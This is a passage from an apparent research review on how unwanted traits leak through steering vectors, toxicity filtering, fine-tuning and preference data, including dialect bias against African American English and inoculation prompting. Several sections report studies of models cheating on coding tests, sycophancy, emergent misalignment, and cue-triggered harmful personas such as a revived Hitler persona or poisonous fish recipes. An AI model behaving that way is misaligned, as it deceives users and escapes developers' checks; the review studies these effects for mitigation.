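Xenos and colleagues ran two of these experiments, changing the mix of examples and deleting the topic direction. Both results indicate that the planted skew caused the damage. Jorgensen and colleagues give less formal evidence. They steered GPT-2 away from toxic comments using either affectionate text written by GPT-3.5 or ordinary non-toxic comments as examples. Both sets reduced toxicity, but only the affectionate one made the text much more positive. The model and the purpose were the same, so the extra positivity came from the choice of examples.

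Evidence of links inside the model is more indirect. Ong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim in which setting steering vectors at right angles did not stop the behaviours from interfering with each other. This would be expected if the model connected the behaviours at a later stage, but the vectors could also have shared contamination along some third direction. In *SteeringSafety*, the same curated example sets shifted political answers in opposite directions in different models, which skew in the examples alone does not easily explain. But Siu and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each model, and for some methods the strength could be negative, which would reverse the effect of any contamination.

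Pairing responses to the same instruction reduces the effect of skew in the training data. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses 72 such pairs for each concept, so side effects are less likely to come from the subject of the instructions than from differences between the responses, such as length. The suite also measures how much results vary when a method uses different samples of the training examples. This reveals quirks of particular samples but not a skew across the whole collection, which every random sample would share.

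The elaboration pattern found by Ong and colleagues could have either of two causes. Prompts that encourage initiative, explanation or examples may be wordier than the prompts they are contrasted with, or may invite longer answers, so that many vectors pick up the same difference. Or the model may have a general tendency to elaborate that many behaviours draw on. Adjusting the judge's scores for length can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't change the vectors. Rebuilding the vectors from example sets whose two sides match in length and detail would show how much of the pattern remains.

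## Audits of models trained to avoid toxic text

In toxicity datasets, labels correlate with unlabelled attributes without anyone planting the correlation. Annotators mark online comments as toxic or not toxic, and developers use these labels to make models write less abuse. The labels don't record a comment's dialect or the groups it mentions. But comments are labelled toxic more often if they are written in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, or if they mention gay people or Muslims. A model that learns to avoid toxic text may therefore learn to avoid AAE and mentions of these groups too.

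### Where the correlation comes from

Part of the bias comes from the annotators. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.36 with "abusive" in the other.

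The AAE tweets in these collections might really have been more offensive, so Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Workers who were told nothing about the dialect judged that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% among workers who were told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Since the tweets were the same, the difference must come from the annotators, though some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of moderation research, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

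Sampling adds to the correlation. Much abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" are over-represented in toxic comments even if every label is right. Data collection can make this worse. The first of the two collections started from a search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, which probably brought in many AAE tweets that use reclaimed slurs harmlessly.

Classifiers trained on such labels wrongly flag AAE tweets as offensive or abusive more often than white-aligned ones, even when the annotators' own labels are the standard. Sap and colleagues report these shares of tweets that a classifier wrongly flagged:

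| Training data and label | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The pattern extends beyond these two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all the classifiers tended to flag AAE at substantially higher rates.

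### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether this bias passes from the labels to a text generator. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium, using a public collection of comments with toxicity labels:

- DAPT fine-tunes the model on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's activations and uses it to adjust those activations during generation.
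- GeDi reweights each possible next token by the probability that the text is non-toxic.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

They then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets. For dialect, they used AAE tweets and versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, which keeps differences in content small. For identity terms, they collected 1,000 other tweets. All the methods that change the model's predictions raised perplexity on white-aligned tweets, and raised it more on AAE tweets and tweets with identity terms. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets (about one extra bit per token) and 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms (about two). The tweets with identity terms are not matched to the others in content, so part of this gap may reflect their topics.

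Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues detoxified the model more strongly with GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400.

GeDi's formula explains why the rise is so steep, since the strength setting $\omega$ is the exponent on the non-toxic probability. Let $g_A$ and $g_W$ be the geometric means of that probability over the words of the AAE and white-aligned tweets. If the rescaling of probabilities has a similar effect on both, the perplexity ratio is

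$$R(\omega) \approx R(0)\left(\frac{g_W}{g_A}\right)^{\omega}$$

If $g_A$ is half of $g_W$ (an invented figure), each unit increase in $\omega$ doubles the ratio, so an increase of seven raises it from 3 to 384. The effect on the output of bias in the small model that guides GeDi can grow exponentially with $\omega$, even if the bias stays the same.

Perplexity only measures how well a model predicts existing text, so Xu and colleagues also had people compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower after AAE prompts, especially in staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. One AAE prompt was about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and GeDi continued it with "Mine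 uh unlimited number of vistors u".

### Filtering the training data of a larger model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Besides PPLM and output filtering, they tried removing toxic documents before training. They scored every document in C4, a large collection of web pages, with Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, Perspective. They then trained new models on only the documents that scored below 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which made up 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection respectively.

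Their measure is loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so an increase of 0.7 doubles the perplexity. These are the results on general text:

| Model | Least toxic web text | Most toxic web text | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| Smaller unfiltered model (417 million parameters) | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

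Filtering also raised the loss more on harmless text about or by minorities than on comparable text. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had nearly the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but the filtered models did worse for women. Among four ethnic groups, the loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans and least on text about European Americans. It also rose more on tweets in African-American English (AAE) than on those in white-aligned English. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on AAE (5.53) than on white-aligned English (4.77), and 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in AAE.

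A small increase in loss does not prove that a method is harmless. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter on the output accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it can raise the loss per token by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

where $n$ is the length of the text in tokens. Consider a filter that blocks texts about women except for one in a hundred million. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by at most 0.18, although the system would practically never write about women.

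The toxicity scores are also misleading after detoxification. Among texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. Human ratings indicate that most texts with very high scores after strong detoxification are false alarms. A developer who keeps lowering the score may therefore be removing mentions of gay people rather than abuse.

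The same problem affects a comparison that seems to show weaker control. According to Perspective, the strictly filtered model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 22% of AAE tweet prompts and 14% of white-aligned ones. Human raters found no such gap, with average toxicity scores of 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for white-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error. The unlabelled attribute therefore leaked, but Ma and colleagues' definition of attribute transfer also requires the desired attribute to weaken, and neither audit provides good evidence that it did.

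### Correlation or general damage

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to correlations in the toxicity data. Their audit shows that detoxification with real data harmed text associated with minorities, but it does not isolate the cause. Strong control may damage any text that is unusual for the model. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the loss arose because the training data were comments rather than tweets.

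Detoxification has general drawbacks. PPLM doubled the perplexity of harmless white-aligned tweets. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), fine-tuning multilingual models to reduce toxicity harmed their general knowledge, as measured by perplexity on neutral text. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that even a safety instruction in the prompt made the output much less varied.

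GeDi's steep curve fits either explanation. A classifier that has learned to treat AAE as toxic would give it a low probability of being non-toxic. But a classifier trained on little AAE might just be uncertain, and give it a probability of 0.5 while giving familiar harmless text nearly 1. In both cases the perplexity ratio grows exponentially with $\omega$.

The results from Welbl and colleagues are harder to explain by general damage. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of the four ethnic groups before filtering, yet its loss rose most. Text about male and female actors was equally easy to predict at first, so difficulty cannot explain why the loss rose more for women. The smaller unfiltered model's loss is 0.25 higher than the 1.4-billion-parameter model's on the least toxic text and 0.29 higher on the most toxic. With the strictest filter, the increases are 0.17 and 0.90.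 Filtering therefore does most damage to the kind of text it removes, unlike a general reduction in ability.

Welbl and colleagues compare the groups only for the filtered models, so the smaller model does not show how much worse a generally weaker model would do on African American English (AAE). A model trained on a random 22% of C4 would be a better control. If its loss on AAE rose as much as the strictly filtered model's, the cause would be the amount of data rather than the choice of documents.

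### What better labels can fix

If the correlation is the cause, correcting the labels should reduce the harm. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested this on classifiers in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They used GPT-3 to translate toxic-labelled AAE tweets into white-aligned English. When a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels (12%).

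They compared relabelling with a training method that discourages reliance on dialect, and with several ways of selecting a third of the data. The best of these selections kept the examples that a classifier found hardest. The last two columns give the share of tweets flagged as toxic in a separate collection in which the authors had reported their race:

| Training | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
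|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training against dialect cues | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling reduced the gap between Black and white authors by about a third, from 5.4 to 3.7 points. A weaker correlation between AAE and toxicity in the training data does not guarantee a less biased classifier. Selecting the hardest examples weakened the correlation more than relabelling did (to 0.29, compared with 0.35) but left the gap almost unchanged at 5.3 points.

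Zhou and colleagues present the method only as a demonstration and warn against using GPT-3's translations in real systems. They checked 50 of the changed labels by hand and agreed with 84% of them. They tested only classifiers. A generator that relies on a better classifier should lose less AAE, but confirming this would require detoxifying the same model once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones.

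Better labels also do not fix the sampling problem. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier may learn and amplify a link between African American English (AAE) and abuse even if every annotation is correct. Fixing that requires more harmless examples in the dialect or about the group. Welbl and colleagues think the trade-off may be avoidable if less biased classifiers become available.

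### Filters and models since 2025

Recent audits confirm that the bias persists in some filters, but they also suggest that ordinary filtering of training data removes far less than the experiments of 2021 did. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages and counted how many mentions of known people disappeared. These are four of the results:

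| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| List of mostly sexual words used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |

Women lost more mentions than men under all four filters, but the losses were small. With Perspective, the threshold explains much of the difference from the results of Welbl and colleagues, whose strictest setting, 0.05, discarded 78% of the documents. Part of the gap between women and men also comes from the content of the pages, since the occupation filtered out most often for Western women was pornographic actor. The count covers only named people, so it provides little evidence about how the filters treat dialect or words such as "gay".

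Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found much larger differences when they examined such words directly. They tested four training filters and three guardrails, models that check prompts and answers while a system is in use. Meta's guardrail, Llama-Guard, flagged 38.1% of sentences with transgender terms and 21.5% of those with cisgender terms. It also flagged 30.1% of sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men. The other two guardrails showed the same pattern, but one of the training filters, a list of slurs, flagged transgender terms less often than cisgender ones.

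These rates cover only sentences that at least one training filter had already flagged, so they greatly overstate how often the guardrails would flag ordinary text. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged sentences in a smaller sample. That sample deliberately included many sentences the systems disagreed on, so this figure probably overstates the error rate too.

The direction of dialect bias also varies. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image-generation prompts. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 32.4% of the same prompts in African American English, but its error rate fell for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect. A developer who used the second filter to select training data might keep more abuse in dialect rather than remove harmless text.

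None of these filter audits compares a generator before and after detoxification. Outsiders often could not make that comparison for current models, because most developers no longer publish their filtering procedures in full, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found in a survey of 55 technical reports.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence on generators. It tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them preferred continuations in standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English (AAE). Adding a steering vector for AAE, without any retraining, changed the models' preference about twice as much as the best alternative, so they must have kept some ability to predict AAE. Toxicity training is only one possible cause of the preference, since AAE is also rare in web text. The study cites *Rejected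 Dialects* (2025) for a similar preference in reward models, which score answers during training.

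## Unlabelled traits in fine-tuning data

Developers of chat models face the same problem when they fine-tune a model on example answers. They may intend the examples to teach one thing, such as solving maths problems, but the examples can also share a language or a tone, or all flatter the user. Chat-model researchers usually call such attributes traits.

Fine-tuning changes a model's default behaviour, so an unwanted trait can appear in answers to people who requested no control. With attribute transfer in the narrow sense, a prefix trained on film reviews affects the text only while it is attached, and the leak may weaken the attribute the user asked for. A fine-tuned model can also learn an unwanted trait without losing the wanted one. Other cases of unintended learning include emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model broadly harmful,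 and subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that show no sign of it.

### Spanish in capital letters

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with correct answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered 100 unrelated chat prompts in capitalised Spanish too. Both traits are corpus-wide tendencies, like IMDb's focus on film.

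Next they trained on the same answers with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) that read "You always speak in Spanish." When they tested the model without this prompt, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the system prompt used in training instead told the model to use capitals, the model wrote in Spanish and almost never used capitals in the test. In this method, called inoculation prompting, researchers explicitly request the unwanted trait during training so that the model learns less of it as a default.

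Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn to use capitals less well, though the smaller Qwen2.5-7B showed no such loss. This is a poor test of whether an unwanted trait interferes with learning a wanted one, as in attribute transfer, because Spanish and capital letters don't compete. If they did, removing the Spanish should have strengthened the capitals.

The method also works when the traits occur in separate examples. After training on answers that were half Spanish and half French, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues added the instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

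### Restaurant reviews that mention the ambiance

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same method at the same time, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, and tested it on a cue that correlated with the label. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using only reviews in which every one tagged as mentioning ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this correlation in the test reviews, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

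Ordinary training on the skewed reviews lowered accuracy, and the best of six inoculation prompts recovered most of the loss. One of the six stated that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. Even the worst of the six did substantially better than a baseline that changed only the instruction at test time. Prompts that named the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than those that named ambiance. The method also helped when food was the cue and the reviews had no tags marking it.

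The link between ambiance and scores is an extreme case of the skewed Yelp selection. It holds in 100% of the examples, so reweighting fails because there are no counterexamples to weight more heavily. Inoculation does not need counterexamples, because the developer tells the model in an instruction which cue accounts for the scores. However, the model was trained to output a number, so the experiment does not show that a model trained to write positive reviews would mention ambiance less.

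### Why asking for a trait reduces learning it

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change in general. The maximum-likelihood derivation supports the same idea. In that derivation, the gain from learning what all the texts share was $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,q)$, where $q$ is the base model's distribution. An instruction $s$ replaces $q$ with $q(x \mid s)$. If $s$ already makes Spanish almost certain, training gains little from making Spanish more probable, but it still gains about as much as before from making capitals more probable.

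The meaning of the instruction matters, as this explanation requires. Tan and colleagues found that, in training on insecure code, a prompt describing subtle errors in the code reduced emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors did not. In another experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". In later training, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a request for capitals, and the reason is unclear.

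Wichers and colleagues offer a simple formula. Let $T_0$ be the level of a trait before training, $T_s$ its level before training when the prompt contains the instruction, and $T^*$ its level in the training answers. After inoculated training, the level without the instruction is

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, with $T_0 = 10$ and $T^* = 90$ throughout. Ordinary training would take every trait to 90.

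| Trait | $T_s$ | After inoculation, $k = 1$ | After inoculation, $k = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 80 | 20 | 12 |
| Wanted, unaffected by the instruction | 10 | 90 | 26 |
| Wanted, also raised by the instruction | 60 | 40 | 16 |

The third row describes a failure that Wichers and colleagues observed. When they trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers, inoculating against brevity left almost all the playfulness intact. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway, and the model associates the two traits, so an instruction that named only playfulness had already supplied both.

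The formula also predicts that the best instructions are those that bring out the unwanted trait most strongly before training. The correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it worked in training was 0.90 for the ambiance cue, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 both for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and for code written only to pass a visible test. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 base model cheat on coding tests, so with $T_s = T_0$ and $k = 1$, the formula predicts no benefit. However, using them in training still reduced the model's cheating.

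### Comparison with the general prefix

The general prefix in focused prefix tuning also absorbs a shared trait, but at a different stage:

| | General prefix | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Traits it covers | Whatever the whole corpus shares | Those the developer names |
| While the main prefix or model trains | Absent | Present |
| During generation | The program subtracts its logits | Absent |
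| Effect on a label-linked trait | Can strengthen it | Weakens it, if the developer names it |

The general prefix can only correct what the specific prefix has already learned, but unlike inoculation, it needs no description of the trait. Inoculation acts earlier and adds no computation during generation. Neither group tried inoculation on IMDb. Putting a phrase such as "The following is a film review" before every example would be an easy way to test it, even with a model that does not follow instructions.

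*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method more similar to the general prefix. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the rest of the model stays fixed. The researchers first train one adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait. They freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the mixed data, then discard the first and keep the second. Like the general prefix, the first adapter is a separate component that carries the trait, but it is present during training, so there is less pressure on the second to learn the trait.

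This approach can handle traits that no prompt brings out. In one test, the training answers were French text in a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not yet write. Models trained with the adapters learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning it. Across nine set-ups, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting. A variant that learned when to weaken the first adapter kept more of them. Riché and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too wide to say how much better the adapters are than the best alternatives.

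### Suppressed, or tied to a cue

A small $k$ can make inoculation look more successful than it is. In the last column of the table of invented scores, the unwanted trait ends at 12, but mainly because little of the training carries over to prompts without the instruction. The wanted trait reaches only 26. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) studied this problem in seven set-ups and found that training with a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can prevent traits from appearing when the prompt is absent, including wanted traits. They report that varying the wording sometimes restored the wanted traits but also often weakened the suppression of the unwanted ones.

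This effect probably explains part of the result for Qwen 2, but not all of it, since unrelated instructions were much less effective than instructions to cheat. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a replication on three 6.9-billion-parameter models, also tested placebo prompts. Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the trait reduced it more than placebos did. In the experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was close to 1 for most traits, so the size of the problem seems to vary widely between set-ups.

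A trait that no longer appears in ordinary answers can return when the prompt contains a certain cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without an inoculation instruction during training, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same format as those answers. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs.

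Putting that instruction back raised the figure to nearly 100%. Other prompts with some of the same words also revived the persona, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A second inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so a developer cannot predict one inoculation prompt's effects from another's.

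A topic can also become the cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none for a road trip. It had linked a subject with harm, much as Hu and Li's model linked restaurants with praise. But here the subject came from the user, and a test with no prompts related to fish would have missed the problem.

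Training a model on answers it wrote itself under the instruction helps, but not reliably. When GPT-4.1 was trained this way to give wrong answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of its answers on other subjects were still harmful under the original instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. The method helped only one of two other models.

### Clean examples, and other costs

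A few examples without the unwanted trait can make inoculation more selective. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studied data in which 95% of the answers had both a wanted and an unwanted trait and 5% had only the wanted one. The mixed examples were given the inoculation prompt. The clean ones were given various neutral or opposite prompts and were repeated until they made up a quarter of the training. On average over six set-ups, the models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than with ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples but giving them the inoculation prompt too helped less, so the gain did not come from repetition alone.

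This means the developer again needs some examples of the rare combination, which inoculation had seemed to make unnecessary. Mistakenly putting mixed examples in the clean set substantially increased the unwanted trait, while mistakenly inoculating clean ones did little harm. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that the unwanted trait still appeared when a prompt asked for it directly.

Replacing the English label in the training prompt with a newly trained token can make such requests harder. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), typing the English label brought back harmful behaviour in 12% to 32% of answers after training with that label, but in at most 8% after training with the new token. The effect on the wanted trait, adding historical background, depended on the model. OLMo showed this trait in 15% to 49% of answers after training with the new token, compared with about 50%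 with the English label.

Whether inoculation reduces sycophancy also depends on how sycophancy is defined. Wichers and colleagues counted how often a model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, and many of their prompts reduced this. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) uses a rebuilt version of that test but counts how often the model rejects the false claim and gives the right answer, which happened rarely. The prompt's wording can matter too. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In two of the six models they tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to follow explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour.

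### Projecting data onto a trait

Inoculation is useful only if the developer suspects a trait in the data. Developers can check for suspected traits with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues proposed them in 2025 for monitoring and controlling a model's character. They also used them for preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction during training and leaves it out afterwards. Like an inoculation adapter, the vector supplies the trait so that the model has less to learn.

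The additive model for steering vectors shows why a projection could reveal a trait before training. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the share of training answers with the trait, $\pi_{\text{own}}$ the share among the model's own answers to the same prompts, and $u$ the trait's direction. If the two sets otherwise differ only in directions at right angles to $u$, the difference between their mean activations, projected onto $u$, has length

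$$(\pi_{\text{data}} - \pi_{\text{own}})\,\|u\|$$

For example, if 60% of the training answers flatter the user and 10% of the model's own answers do, the projection is half the length of $u$. The measure doesn't require particular words, so it could detect flattery that a list of phrases would miss. But if the examples used to build the direction are skewed towards a topic, the direction would also respond to that topic.

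A related method ranks individual training examples. For preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers, it subtracts the mean activation of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one and compares the result with the direction of an unwanted behaviour. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri used this method to remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, which reduced one unwanted behaviour by 63%. This worked better than asking a language model to judge the examples.

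The same paper tried the method on sycophancy, and removing as many as 60,000 examples did not reduce it. The paper attributes this to the behaviour being spread thinly over the data. If 5% of the examples have a projection of 1 and the rest have 0, a filter can find that 5%. If every example has a projection of 0.05, the average is the same but no example stands out. The average projection could therefore correctly predict a shift that filtering cannot prevent.

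Researchers can also use the projection during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) extracts each trait's direction once from the original model. At each checkpoint, it averages the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and projects the average onto every direction. A rise doesn't necessarily mean that the data taught the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of one model, each fine-tuned for a different trait, and found that all had moved partly in the same direction. This shared movement accounted for about half the length of each shift, so two shifts would have a cosine of roughly 0.27 even if they had nothing else in common.

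Training on neutral data can also change a trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how likely a model was to name various animals while it trained on data with no intended preference. The probabilities moved irregularly, and those that started higher fluctuated more (the correlation between starting probability and fluctuation was 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another). A fair test therefore compares the model with one fine-tuned on similar data without the trait. Extracting a direction for a trait can also fail. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit that uses persona vectors, describes traits for which the standard procedure finds no usable direction, though using one from a related fine-tuned model can help.

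### Finding attributes without naming them first

A persona vector still requires someone to choose the trait. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, search preference data for attributes that nobody has specified, in three steps:

1. A text-embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the program subtracts one answer's vector from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 features that describe these differences. On average, four are active for each pair.
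2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the program keeps it only if the resulting labels correlate significantly with the feature.
3. A regression estimates how each feature affects the chance that people prefer an answer:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

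Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the answers, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Including length prevents its effect from being attributed to features that merely accompany longer answers.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted preferences with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the text itself scored 0.766. In one dataset, some annotators had explained their choices. An active feature matched 60% of these explanations, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method therefore recovers some of the reasons people give, but it also matches fairly often by chance.

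The search found preferences that a developer might not want to teach. In data from LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often because voters preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the chance of winning by 34 points. Most of that dataset's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing, and Movva and colleagues conclude from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

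The refusal feature was tested by reversing the human choice in the 1,000 pairs where it was strongest and training a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test where guessing would give 25% rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and other abilities did not change significantly. Reversing the labels teaches the opposite preference as well as removing the original one, so the increase does not measure the effect of the bad labels alone. The result is also for a model that scores text rather than one that writes it.

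The method can find only attributes that differ within a pair. If both answers are always about films, the topic cancels out in the first step, as it would in a steering vector. The search therefore suits traits linked to the labels, but it can miss one that runs through the whole corpus. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people instead explain their choices in their own words, and a language model condenses their reasons into a few named dimensions. This approach probably has the same gap, because annotators are unlikely to mention a feature that both answers share.
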